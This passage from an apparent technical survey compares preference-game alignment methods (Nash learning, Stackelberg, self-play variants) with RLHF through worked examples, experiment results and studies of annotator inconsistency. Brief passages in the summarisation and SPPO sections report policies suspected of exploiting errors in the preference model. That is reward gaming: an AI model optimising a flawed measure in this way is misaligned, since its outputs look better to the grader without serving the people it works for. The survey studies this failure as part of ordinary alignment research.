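Subtracting the second from the first leaves p − 1/2, whatever q is. The equilibrium odds are therefore exp((p − 1/2)/τ), the same formula as for IPO with a uniform opponent. At τ = 0.1, a 60% preference gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and a 99% preference gives about 134 to 1. For the same two preferences, RLHF at β = 0.1 gives 58 to 1 and about 9 × 10¹⁹ to 1.

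Part of that contrast arises because τ divides a probability and β divides a score, so the two weights are on different scales. As with IPO, the game's weight has to be about a quarter of RLHF's for the two to agree on evenly matched responses. With β adjusted to 0.4, RLHF gives 2.8 to 1 for the 60% preference, close to the game's 2.7, but still gives 97,500 to 1 for the 99% preference.

The remaining difference arises because a win rate is bounded and a score is not. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, give this as the intuitive reason that DPO can over-optimise. The KL penalty can still be weak when the payoff is bounded. However many responses there are, the game can multiply the reference odds by up to exp(1/τ), which is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and 10⁴³ at τ = 0.01.

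With only two responses, RLHF can produce any policy the game can, and vice versa, with a suitable choice of weight. This is no longer true with three responses. Suppose the reference policy usually writes an ordinary answer, sometimes a good one and rarely a brilliant one, and that BT holds exactly with scores of 0, 3 and 8. The weights below give both trained policies the same KL divergence from the reference, about 0.06.

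| Policy | Ordinary (0) | Good (3) | Brilliant (8) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90% | 9% | 1% | 0.35 |
| Game, τ = 0.5 | 78.3% | 18.9% | 2.8% | 0.79 |
| RLHF, β = 4.75 | 80.1% | 15.1% | 4.8% | 0.84 |

RLHF's policy has the higher average score, but the game's policy beats it in 50.5% of comparisons. The brilliant answer scores five points more than the good one, but this raises the win rate against the ordinary answer, the most common response, by less than five percentage points, from 95% to 99.97%.

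The incentive would be different against a policy that always wrote the good answer, because the brilliant answer would win 99% of comparisons and the good one only half. In the game, the odds between two responses therefore depend on the other responses the policy produces, while in RLHF they depend only on the two responses' scores and reference probabilities.

### A policy that cannot choose freely

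The two objectives can also disagree without an explicit penalty, as in the earlier example from Munos and colleagues about score gaps. Its three responses score 0, log 9 and log 2, and BT holds exactly. Annotators prefer response 2 to response 1 with probability 9/10, response 3 to response 1 with probability 2/3, and response 2 to response 3 with probability 9/11. As before, the policy must write response 1 twice as often as response 2. A language model could face a similar restriction when asked for a proof. If it attempts a full proof, it produces a correct one a third of the time (response 2) and a broken one otherwise (response 1). It can also write a safe but incomplete sketch (response 3). The policy controls how often it attempts a full proof, but not how often an attempt succeeds.

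Let q be the probability of response 2. The policy then writes response 1 with probability 2q and response 3 with probability 1 − 3q, and its average score is

q log 9 + (1 − 3q) log 2 = log 2 + q log(9/8)

The score rises with q, so the reward-maximising policy always attempts the proof, writing the three responses with probabilities 2/3, 1/3 and 0.

In direct comparisons, however, the sketch wins with probability

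(2/3)(2/3) + (1/3)(2/11) = 4/9 + 2/33 = 50/99

or about 50.5%. Every other allowed policy is a mixture of sketches and proof attempts, so always writing the sketch beats them all and is the equilibrium of the restricted game.

A successful proof scores 1.50 points higher than the sketch, and a failed one scores 0.69 points lower. Two failures lose 1.39 points, less than one success gains, so the gamble raises the average score. But a successful proof beats the sketch in 81.8% of comparisons, 31.8 percentage points above half, while a failed one wins 33.3%, which is 16.7 below half. Two failures therefore lose 33.3 percentage points, more than one success gains, so the gamble lowers the average win rate against the sketch.

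The margins here are tiny, but they can be larger with other scores. If a correct proof scored 10 and a sketch 2, always attempting the proof would average 3.33, more than the sketch's 2, yet the sketch would win 59% of comparisons.

In Munos and colleagues' version with a KL penalty, the policy would first set the probability of response 3, then divide the rest between the other two responses. A strong penalty would apply only to the second step, holding those two near a 2 to 1 ratio. If it applied to the whole policy, it would also restrict the probability of response 3.

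### Averaging probabilities or averaging log-odds

The game and RLHF both average something over pairs of responses. The game averages preference probabilities, while RLHF under BT in effect averages log-odds.

RLHF can also be written as a game. Replace the win rate in the first player's payoff with the average log-odds of winning, and use β for the penalty weight. The log-odds of y over y' are the negative of those of y' over y, so the payoffs still add up to a constant. If BT holds, the first player receives

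E[r(y)] − E[r(y')] − β KL(π ‖ μ) + β KL(π' ‖ μ)

where y comes from π and y' from π'. The opponent's policy now contributes only a separate amount that the first player cannot change. Each player's best policy is the RLHF optimum, whatever the other does. The opponent matters in the original game because the logistic curve bends, so the value of an extra point of score depends on which response it has to beat.

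Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds can even give different winners. Suppose three pairings are equally common, and annotators prefer the first side 99% of the time in one and 20% of the time in each of the other two. The average probability is 46%, so the first side loses overall. But the average log-odds are 0.61, which corresponds to a 65% preference for the first side.

Paulus and colleagues use the second kind of average in a derivation. They train two language models together, one that rewrites prompts and one that answers them. To train the first, they need a preference between two prompts, each of which could receive many different answers. They take the log-odds for each pair of answers, average them, and convert the result back to a probability:

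P̄ = σ( E[ log(P/(1 − P)) ] )

Under BT this is consistent, because the average log-odds equal the difference between the average rewards that the two prompts earn.

Their loss does not estimate this quantity. They sample one answer to each prompt, record which answer wins, and train a model to predict the win probability from the two prompts alone. The best fit to this data is the average win frequency, which is 46% in the example above, not 65%. Averaging log-odds would require estimating the win probability for each pair of answers first. Paulus and colleagues also give a version without the BT assumption, in which each model plays a regularised game like that of Munos and colleagues and the objective averages probabilities directly.

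### The case for win rate

The most general argument for optimising win rate comes from Zhang and Ranganath. They ask which numerical evaluations of a policy respect the data that annotators provide, and impose two conditions:

- If there is one prompt, the policy always writes y and the opponent always writes y', the evaluation must be a strictly increasing function h of P(y ≻ y').
- Mixtures must count in proportion to their frequency. If a policy behaves like one policy 70% of the time and like another 30% of the time, its evaluation must be the same 70/30 average of theirs. The same applies to mixtures of prompts and of opponents.

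Any policy is a mixture of policies that each produce a single response, so the second condition reduces every evaluation to cases covered by the first. The only evaluations that satisfy both conditions are averages of h(P(y ≻ y')) over prompts, the policy's responses and the opponent's responses. Zhang and Ranganath call such an average the h-win rate, which is the ordinary win rate when h leaves probabilities unchanged.

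This rules out several measures that researchers use. One is accuracy at ranking a fixed set of response pairs, because the policy may almost never produce those responses. Another is the DPO loss, which can fall while the policy moves probability to bad responses outside the dataset.

However, the theorem does not show whether the game or RLHF is better. Log-odds are a strictly increasing function of probability, so the average reward is also an h-win rate if BT holds. If BT is false, the average of a fitted reward may not match any h-win rate, in which case the argument counts against RLHF. Zhang and Ranganath also doubt that plain probabilities are always the right choice. Different functions h emphasise different parts of the probability range, and some, such as the logarithm, give games that are not constant-sum.

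Plain probabilities are more practical than log-odds because they stay finite when annotators are unanimous. A single judgement, recorded as 1 or 0, is also an unbiased estimate of the preference probability, whereas no fixed number of judgements gives an unbiased estimate of the log-odds.

Framing the problem this way also makes it possible to calculate what simpler methods can achieve. Suppose developers sample pairs from a policy and then train it to imitate the winners. Zhang and Ranganath prove that, for a single prompt, the ideal result beats the original policy with probability

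1/2 + 2 Var(w)

where w is a response's win rate against the original policy and the variance is over that policy's responses. With two equally likely responses and a 60% preference, imitation reaches a win rate of 50.5%. The equilibrium policy at τ = 0.1 reaches 52.3%, and always writing the better response reaches 55%.

Zhang and Ranganath found that choosing a better objective did not reliably produce better models. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on two datasets and measured each trained model's win rate against the starting model, with another model as judge. All the objectives used the starting model as a fixed opponent. With BT probabilities and a penalty weight of 0.1, averaging log-odds and averaging probabilities gave win rates of 69.4% and 69.9% on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, but 66.7% and 54.3% on OpenAssistant conversations. Across all settings,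 no choice of h was consistently best, and the reduction in training loss predicted the win rate better than the choice of h did. A weight of 0.1 is also a much stronger penalty on probabilities than on log-odds, so the comparison at equal weights is uneven.

### What an average can hide

Horwitz and colleagues criticise the game of Munos and colleagues for optimising an average win rate, and their objection applies to any method that does so. Suppose one response beats every opposing response 60% of the time, and another wins 75% of the time against four fifths of them and always loses to the rest. Both have an average win rate of 60%, so the game treats them as equally good.

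Horwitz and colleagues replace the average with a risk measure, a function that gives extra weight to bad outcomes. Conditional value at risk, for example, averages only the worst share of cases. If that share is one fifth, the first response keeps its 60% and the second falls to zero. The equilibrium equation keeps its form, with the risk-adjusted win rate in the exponent. They prove that for convex risk measures, including conditional value at risk, the two players still use the same policy at equilibrium, so developers need to train only one. They report better safety results in their experiments, with no statistically significant loss in ordinary win rate.

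The disagreement with Zhang and Ranganath is over their second condition, which requires an evaluation to count every case in proportion to its frequency. A risk measure violates this condition because it gives extra weight to rare failures. Whether someone accepts the condition will depend on whether they care most about the average comparison or about the worst prompts or users.

The bounded payoff makes this problem worse. It prevents a few excellent responses from dominating training, but it also limits how much a few terrible ones can lower the payoff, because a response can do no worse than lose every comparison, however harmful it is. If a policy that wins half its comparisons replaces 1% of its responses with dangerous ones that always lose, its win rate falls by only half a percentage point.

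Horwitz and colleagues motivate their work with examples of vulnerable users, such as people whom chatbots drew into delusions. Their main results apply the risk measure to the opponent's responses, which protects a policy against rival answers that beat it badly. Protecting particular users would require applying the measure to prompts or annotators, which their framework also allows.

### A second player who sees the first answer

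In the Nash game, neither player sees the other's response before choosing. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, let them move in turn. A Leader writes a response y, and a Follower reads it and writes a reply y' that tries to beat it. The Follower's policy ω(y'|y) therefore depends on the Leader's actual response as well as the prompt. For a single prompt, the Leader maximises and the Follower minimises

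E[ P(y ≻ y') + τ_F KL(ω(·|y) ‖ ω_ref(·|y)) ] − τ_L KL(π ‖ μ)

where ω_ref is the Follower's reference policy. Each player has a penalty weight, τ_L for the Leader and τ_F for the Follower.

Pásztor and colleagues prove that the solution is unique when both weights are positive. Working backwards from the Follower gives it explicitly. Once the Leader has written y, the Follower faces an RLHF-style problem whose best policy is

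ω(y'|y) ∝ ω_ref(y'|y) exp(P(y' ≻ y)/τ_F)

Substituting this into the objective gives each of the Leader's responses a value that already accounts for the reply:

V(y) = −τ_F log Σ ω_ref(y'|y) exp(−P(y ≻ y')/τ_F)

where the sum runs over all the Follower's possible replies. The Leader's best policy is then proportional to μ(y) exp(V(y)/τ_L). Unlike the Nash equilibrium, neither formula contains the policy it defines.

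The Follower's penalty τ_F determines how strong an opponent each response y faces. When τ_F is very large, the Follower stays at its reference policy, and V(y) is the win rate against a fixed opponent, as in IPO. When τ_F is close to zero, V(y) is the win rate against the reply that does best against y. Between these extremes, V(y) gives extra weight to replies that beat y, so it is a risk-adjusted win rate of the kind Horwitz and colleagues recommend.

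With two responses and uniform reference policies, V(y) − V(y') is again p − 1/2, so the Leader's odds match the Nash odds when τ_L = τ. If BT holds and there are no penalties or restrictions, the Leader always writes the top-scoring response, because a Follower could beat any other response more than half the time by writing the top-scoring one. Pásztor and colleagues show that without penalties there is always a solution in which neither player randomises, which matters most when preferences form a cycle.

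Restrictions on the responses players can write can make the Stackelberg and Nash solutions differ, even under BT. In the earlier choice between a sketch and a proof attempt, suppose the Follower can write any response. It then always replies with a correct proof, and the Leader wins 18% of the time with the sketch and 23% by attempting the proof. The Leader therefore attempts the proof, whereas the Nash player chose the sketch. If the Follower's proof attempts also succeed only one time in three, the Leader wins 50% of the time with the sketch and 48% with the attempt, so it writes the sketch. Training the Leader against an unrealistically capable Follower could therefore make it take more risks.

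The Follower is also useful after training, because it can revise answers. Pásztor and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small language model, to play both roles, prompting it for an improved answer when it played the Follower. A preference model judged the answers. The Leader's answers beat those of a reward-maximising baseline 61% of the time and tied with those of a policy trained on the Nash game. The Follower's revisions beat the Leader's own answers 60.5% of the time. When the researchers asked the Nash-trained policy to improve its own answers, the revisions won only 49% of comparisons, so the Follower's gain did not come simply from asking for a second draft.

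For the 8-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark that uses GPT-4 to compare answers, rose from 9% for the starting model to 35% for the Leader and 45% for the Follower. On IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit instructions, accuracy rose from 67% to 72% for the Leader but fell to 62% for the Follower. The starting model showed a similar drop when it played the Follower, which the researchers suggest may result from the longer prompt.

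## Where training gets the game's probabilities

The equilibrium equation of a preference game contains each response's average win rate against the responses a policy generates. A language model can write too many responses for anyone to compute that average exactly, so training estimates it from sampled pairs.

### One training step

Munos and colleagues train the policy by repeating one short procedure. They draw a prompt x, sample a response y from the current policy π, and sample a second response y' from an opponent. A preference model then estimates P(y ≻ y' | x), and the policy's weights move in the direction

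[ P(y ≻ y' | x) − 1/2 − τ log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) ] ∇ log π(y|x)

The gradient ∇ log π(y|x) points towards weights that make y more probable. The sign of the bracket determines whether the weights move in that direction or the opposite one, and its size determines how far. Without the 1/2, the update for nearly every sampled response would push its probability up, and only the differences between these updates would matter. Subtracting the 1/2 doesn't change the average update, because the average of ∇ log π over the policy's own responses is zero, but it reduces the noise.

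The last term in the bracket is the KL penalty. Suppose y has a 70% chance of beating y' and τ is 0.1. The bracket is then 0.2 minus a tenth of the log-ratio, so the update stops raising y's probability once the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference policy to generate y.

### Choosing the opponent

Several game-solving algorithms share one idealised update, which treats the policy as a list of probabilities that can change freely:

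log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ητ) log π_t(y) + ητ log μ(y) + η P(y ≻ ν_t) + constant

Here t is the step number, η is the step size and ν_t is the opponent. The first two terms pull the policy towards the reference, and the third rewards responses that beat the opponent. If the opponent is the policy itself and the policy has stopped changing, the equation reduces to the equilibrium equation.

Using the current policy as the opponent gives self-play, which game theorists call online mirror descent. In Nash-MD, the algorithm that Munos and colleagues introduced, the opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

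ν_t(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) μ(y)^(ητ)

Their proof follows the KL divergence from the equilibrium policy π* to the current policy. Each step satisfies

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ητ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η²

The win-rate term contributes nothing harmful to this bound, because no opponent, including the mixture, can beat the equilibrium policy in the regularised game. With a constant step size, though, the 2η² never goes away. The opponent also remains a mixture, so the policy generally settles near the equilibrium instead of on it. Munos and colleagues therefore shrink the step size as η = 2/(τ(t+2)), which gives, after T steps,

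KL(π* ‖ π_T) ≤ 8/(τ²(T+1))

The guarantee covers the final policy, whereas many older algorithms guarantee only that the average of all the policies produced during training converges. Using that average would mean storing every version of the language model. But the bound is loose when the penalty is weak. At τ = 0.1, the bound takes about 80,000 steps to reach 0.01. The bound is 12.5 at τ = 0.008 and 10,000 steps, the settings that Munos and colleagues used on a language model.

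Munos and colleagues' practical version also departs from the theory. Nobody can sample a whole response directly from the geometric mixture, because its normalising constant is a sum over every possible response. They instead mix the two models' next-token log-probabilities, sample a token and repeat, which gives a somewhat different distribution. They also take one gradient step per opponent and keep the mixing weight constant.

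*Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)*, by Zhou, Fazel and Du (2025), makes a trial self-play update to get an opponent, then returns to the starting policy and updates it against that opponent.

With only two responses, all these opponents lead to the same update, because the difference between the responses' win rates is p − 1/2 against any opponent. The updates can differ greatly when preferences form a cycle. For example, take a cycle of three responses in which each always beats the next, with a uniform reference policy, which makes the equilibrium uniform too. With τ = 0.01 and η = 1, a self-play step near the equilibrium multiplies the distance from it by 1.03, so the policy spirals outwards. Nash-MD does almost the same at that step size, but EGPO multiplies the distance by 0.95. At η = 0.1, all three approach the equilibrium slowly.

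Zhou and colleagues prove that EGPO's distance from the equilibrium shrinks by a constant factor per step, and that noisy preference estimates add a fixed error without slowing convergence. The proof requires a step size below 1/(τ + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. This limit is usable for ten responses but effectively zero for the 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, so the rate doesn't apply to language models.

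### From updates to losses

SPPO, a self-play method that Wu and colleagues proposed in 2024, turns the idealised update into a regression. In each round it samples responses from the latest policy π_t, estimates their win rates against that same policy, and minimises the average of

[ log(π(y)/π_t(y)) − η( P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2 ) ]²

A response that wins 70% of the time gets a target increase of 0.2η in its log-probability. The loss doesn't include a reference policy, so with two responses, each round adds η(p − 1/2) to the log-odds indefinitely. A KL penalty would stop the log-odds at (p − 1/2)/τ above the reference policy's. *RSPO* (Tang, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) keeps this loss and adds a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

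Online IPO uses the IPO loss on fresh pairs from the current policy. If I is 1 when y wins and 0 when it loses, and h(y,y') is the log-ratio gap, the loss for a pair is

[ h(y,y') − (I − 1/2)/τ ]²

The targets are the same as in ordinary IPO, but the opponent now improves with the policy. Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) show in *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* that the gradient for each pair is the same, up to a constant, as in a self-play step that updates both responses. They prove that this method converges if the KL penalty is strong enough. With a weaker penalty, it may be unstable, as in the cycle above.

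Their remedy, Nash Prox, adds a second KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a slowly updated copy of itself. This strengthens the overall penalty during training without changing the equilibrium, because the extra penalty is zero once the policy matches its copy.

EGPO's loss compares two responses, y and y', with a third, y'', from the trial policy. The target for h(y,y') is the difference between the results of the two comparisons, divided by τ. In theory, y and y' come from a uniform distribution over all responses, most of which would be gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximate that distribution by sampling from the current policy at a high temperature, choosing each token from the ten most likely.

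| Method | Opponent | Use of the preference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD | Mixture of current and reference policies | Reward for the sampled response |
| SPPO | Policy at the start of the round | Target for the change in a response's log-probability |
| RSPO | Policy at the start of the round | SPPO's target, plus a penalty towards the reference |
| INPO | Current policy | Choice of winner and loser for a loss like those of DPO and IPO |
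| Online IPO | Current policy | Target for the log-ratio gap of a pair |
| EGPO | Trial policy one step ahead | Target for the gap, from two comparisons with a third response |
| Nash Prox | Current policy | Online IPO's target, plus a penalty towards a slow copy |

Zhang and colleagues proposed INPO in 2024, and Zhou and colleagues describe it as a small modification of self-play. Tang and colleagues object that loss functions built on pairs of winning and losing responses can widen the gap between the two without making the winner more probable, a weakness that also affects DPO.

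### What supplied the probabilities

None of these algorithms requires the Bradley-Terry model. They only need something that takes two responses and returns a preference. All four sets of language-model experiments used a pairwise preference model for this.

| Experiments | Preferences in training | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|
| Munos and colleagues | Pairwise T5X-XL, 3 billion parameters | PaLM 2 Large, prompted to pick the better summary |
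| Tang and colleagues | Mainly PairRM, a pairwise model with 0.4 billion parameters | AlpacaEval 2.0 and other benchmarks |
| Zhou and colleagues | Pairwise Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | The same pairwise Gemma 2 |
| Tiapkin and colleagues | Pairwise Gemma 2, 2 billion parameters | Gemma 3, 27 billion parameters |

Munos and colleagues built their preference model by prompting a language model to pick the better of two summaries, then fine-tuning it on 92,820 human comparisons. Its choices matched people's on about 78% of test pairs at best, against 76% for a BT reward model of the same size. Tang and colleagues sampled five responses per prompt and averaged PairRM's probabilities over them, so each win rate came from only a few comparisons.

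A person can also supply the preference directly. Munos and colleagues point out that the 1 or 0 from a single human choice can replace P(y ≻ y' | x) in their update. The bracketed term is linear in the probability, so the update stays the same on average and only becomes noisier. The squared losses have the same property.

The substitution works only if the label is a random draw with the right probability. Suppose 51% of annotators prefer y to y', and developers replace them with a reward model that always picks the response with the higher score, so the label is always 1. With two responses, a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.1, the equilibrium odds should be 1.1 to 1, but the target odds under these labels are 148 to 1. Because the squared loss treats labels as samples of a probability, a narrow majority has the same effect as a unanimous one. Passing the reward model's score gap through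 σ would avoid this error if the gap is the right size.

### A game with Bradley-Terry probabilities

Developers who already have a reward model can use σ(r(x,y) − r(x,y')) as the preference probability in any of these methods. The code for MPO (magnetic preference optimisation), another game-solving algorithm, was set up for BT preferences, so Zhou and colleagues had to modify it to test MPO on general preferences.

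Using BT probabilities in the game brings back the restrictions that the game was meant to remove. In the earlier cycle, each response beats the next two thirds of the time. If the reference policy is uniform, the equilibrium under the true preferences is to write each response a third of the time. If developers fit a reward model to pairs in which response 1 appeared twice as often as each of the others, the fitted scores are 0, −0.17 and 0.17, as before. At τ = 0.01, the equilibrium under the fitted probabilities is to write response 3 about 98% of the time. Response 2 would beat that policy in about two thirds of real comparisons.

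The algorithm would have solved its game correctly, and the error would lie in the fitted scores. With a KL penalty, a BT-based game still has a bounded payoff, which limits the influence of extreme scores. Without the penalty, the game has the same solution as maximising the score.

The experiments in the table avoid this problem, but they don't measure how much it would have harmed the results. Measuring that would take two runs of the same algorithm, one with a pairwise model and one with BT probabilities fitted to the same comparisons.

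### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested Nash-MD on summarising Reddit posts. They started every policy from the same fine-tuned model, which also served as the reference, and trained each for 10,000 steps. The RLHF baseline maximised the score from the BT reward model. To compare any two policies, they had PaLM 2 Large judge 2,000 pairs of summaries, which gives a margin of error of at most 2.3 percentage points.

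| Share of the reference policy in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF baseline | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (self-play) | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 12.5% | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 25% | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 37.5% | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 50% | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 62.5% | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 75% | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 100% (fixed opponent) | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The RLHF baseline beat the starting model 99% of the time, so all of these methods improved greatly on that model. The clearest result is that the fixed-opponent policy, which trained only to beat the starting model, beat it less often than any other policy in the table did. Munos and colleagues suspect that it learned to exploit the preference model's errors on comparisons with that one opponent. It may also have run out of useful signal, because almost every summary came to beat that opponent.

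The 59.8% is harder to interpret because it is the best of several settings. When the reference share rises from 12.5% to 25%, the win rate falls by eight points, then recovers at 37.5%. Sampling error in the evaluation is too small to explain that swing, so differences between training runs probably contributed.

Munos and colleagues warn against using the experiment to judge whether the game or RLHF is better. The game used a learned preference model and RLHF used a learned reward model, and the quality of those models affects the outcome. The researchers did not tune the methods heavily, and they describe the experiment as an illustration that the approach can work in practice. Because the preference model and the objective changed together, either could explain a win for Nash-MD.

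The score also depended on the judge. The best setting scored 76.9% against the RLHF baseline when judged by the training preference model with the KL penalty included, 17 points more than when judged by PaLM 2. Part of that difference came from using the same measure for training and judging.

### Adding a penalty to self-play

Without a penalty towards the reference, further training can make a policy worse, as happened with SPPO. Wu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with SPPO for three rounds, and its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 24.8% after the first round to 28.5% after the third. When Tang and colleagues replicated the training and extended it to nine rounds, the win rate peaked at 29.2%, again in the third round, and then declined. They attribute the decline to over-optimisation, in which the policy moves towards responses that PairRM scores inaccurately.

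The regularised version started lower, at 23.2%, but reached 35.4% by the third round. It combined the usual KL penalty with a forward KL penalty, KL(μ ‖ π), which averages over the reference policy's responses instead of the trained policy's. With the usual penalty alone, it reached 34.2%, so that penalty accounts for most of the improvement. That penalty also made the responses to each prompt more varied.

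The gain was smaller on other models, from 38.8% to 43.7% on an 8-billion-parameter Llama and from 50.5% to 51.8% on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Tang and colleagues chose the type and weight of the penalty separately for each model, and on Mistral they combined the two penalties to raise the AlpacaEval figure, so these results may somewhat overstate the gain. On Llama, adding the penalty while keeping PairRM worked about as well as unregularised SPPO with an 8-billion-parameter preference model, so a penalty can at least partly make up for a weak source of probabilities.

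### Comparing the game-solving methods

Zhou and colleagues trained six methods on safety prompts and compared their best checkpoints. EGPO beat the reference policy 77.4% of the time, ahead of Nash-MD at 72.9%, self-play at 72.8% and MPO at 71.9%. In direct comparisons, EGPO beat MPO only 51% to 53% of the time. All these figures come from the preference model that supplied the training signal, which the study treats as the ground truth. They measure how well each method optimised that model, and don't measure whether people would prefer the results.

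The largest difference was between two versions of Nash-MD with the same mixing weight. The version that used a squared loss on pairs reached 72.9%, while the policy-gradient version, closer to the one Munos and colleagues ran, reached 55.2%. How developers implement the update, including how they sample responses, may therefore matter more than which opponent they choose.

MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but won about 51% to 54% of its direct comparisons with Nash-MD. This isn't a cycle, since MPO beat both Nash-MD and the reference policy, though Zhou and colleagues call it non-transitive. It doesn't rule out BT either, because a policy that writes an excellent response 55% of the time and a terrible one otherwise can beat a steadily good policy 55% of the time and still do worse than that policy against a mediocre one.

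Tiapkin and colleagues provide the more independent test, because a much larger model judged the results. They trained Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, and Nash Prox beat online IPO in 56.3% of comparisons and online DPO in 53.4%, with margins of error of 1.7 points at 99.9% confidence. They left out Nash-MD and EGPO because the available implementations were too slow, needing an estimated thousand or so GPU-hours per configuration. Online DPO, whose loss assumes the Bradley-Terry model, beat online IPO, whose loss doesn't, in 52.8% of comparisons, so dropping that assumption was not enough to produce a better policy on this task.

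## One annotator: inconsistency, ties and order effects

Every objective so far treats an annotator's choice as a random draw whose probability depends only on the prompt and the two responses. BT therefore predicts that an annotator shown the same pair twice will sometimes reverse their choice, most often when the scores are close. If they pick response y with probability p each time and don't remember their last answer, they make the same choice twice with probability p² + (1 − p)². That is 61% at a score gap of 1, 79% at a gap of 2 and 96% at a gap of 4.

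Other errors don't shrink as the gap grows. An annotator who misclicks, or skims both answers, may get an obvious pair wrong as easily as a subtle one. A habit of picking the answer on the left, or the longer one, pushes many choices in the same direction. An annotator with no preference still has to pick an answer. If they pick at random, BT works well, because a 50% preference gives a gap of zero, which matches their indifference. If they fall back on a habit, the fitted scores will be higher for whatever the habit favours.

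Even random lapses can make an annotator's choices violate BT when their underlying preferences follow it exactly. Suppose the annotator's true scores for a, b and c are 4, 2 and 0, and they click at random one time in ten. They then choose a over b, and b over c, 84% of the time, and a over c 93% of the time. The log-odds are 1.68, 1.68 and 2.65, but under BT the third should be the sum of the first two, 3.36. The lapses cut the narrow gaps by a sixth and the wide one by a third, so the choices fail the triple-product test.

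### Asking the same person twice

Most preference datasets can't show how consistent annotators are, because no annotator judges the same pair twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is an exception. Its participants compared two answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, one written with access to stored facts about them and one without. They rated each pair on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier choices.

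| First judgement | Same response preferred again | Score gap implied by BT |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 0.9 |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 1.7 |
| Both together | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 1.4 |

The last column shows the log-odds of the p that solves the formula above, assuming every pair in a row has the same p. Under that assumption, even "much better" corresponds to a p of only about 85%.

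The two groups differ by 15 percentage points, but the sample is small and the standard error of that difference is about 11, so it could easily be due to chance. If the second session also offered "about the same", some of the 24 choices that weren't repeated may have changed to a tie rather than reversed. The researchers also chose pairs that differed substantially in content, so the rates may not apply to pairs of similar answers.

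In a larger experiment, Wu (2026, *Aligning to Illusions*) tested whether people notice when their choice is switched. Fifty people chose between pairs of AI responses. On four trials each, the next page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen, and they had to justify the choice. They missed 91% of the 200 swaps. Psychologists call this choice blindness and had already found it with photographs of faces.

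Wu takes the result as evidence that people construct their preferences while answering. But the justification page showed only one response, so participants had to remember what they had read. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice without reporting anything odd. The experiment also did not test whether participants would choose differently on a second look. In ordinary annotation, nobody swaps the answers, and the dataset records what the annotator clicked. Still, the experiment suggests that asking annotators to explain a choice is a weak check on it.

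*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) includes another small repeat test, in which annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they repeated 24 judgements with the responses in reverse order, they gave the same overall rating 16 times, and the average change was a third of a point. These judgements were fairly stable, but people may find similarity easier to judge than preference.

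### Answers with no opinion behind them

In 1964 Philip Converse found that many people who answered the same political question twice, months apart, gave almost unrelated answers. Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers that people without an opinion give because someone asked. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much human feedback on AI has the same flaw. They analyse two datasets of ratings rather than pairwise choices. In PRISM, people scored models' responses on a 100-point scale, and in PluriHarms, people scored how harmful a prompt was.

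PRISM identified 683 cases in which one person rated near-identical material twice. In 136 of them, the scores differed by at least 15 points. More than half of the 136 involved different responses to the same prompt, which may deserve different scores. That left 44 cases in which the same person rated the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. One annotator rated the response "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to the prompt "Hello" three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100.

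The researchers classed 25 of the 44 as non-attitudes. They classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people assemble on the spot from whatever comes to mind. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could call that reply balanced or evasive. Four more looked like confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled view. The researchers selected the 44 cases because their ratings differed by at least 15 points, so the cases show that large swings happen but not how often. The classification also depends on the coders' judgement of whether anyone could hold a preference about a greeting.

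PluriHarms contains no repeated prompts, so the researchers compared the harm ratings that the same person gave to prompts with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, the two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for help defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version of it.

Each PluriHarms annotator also has an inconsistency ratio, which is the variance of their ratings within a theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance in random sets of their ratings. Filtering out annotators with high ratios flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted mean ratings by over 13 points.

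Both results need qualifying. The 13.19 points are the gap between the average ratings of the more consistent and less consistent halves. If both halves rated equally many prompts, removing one would move the overall average by only about 6.6 points. The researchers determined the labels by majority vote among five randomly sampled annotators. In their appendix, they report 17 flipped prompts when they sampled all five from the more consistent half, and 11 when they sampled all five from the less consistent half. Sampling from a random half would probably flip some labels too, but they don't report that comparison.

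The ratio doesn't test whether an annotator would give the same ratings twice, either. A person who carefully distinguishes mild from serious invasions of privacy will have a high variance within that theme, and so look inconsistent, even if they would give the same ratings tomorrow. Still, annotators with lower ratios rated prompts as more harmful overall, with a correlation of −0.65, so if the ratio does measure unreliability, that unreliability isn't noise that averages out.

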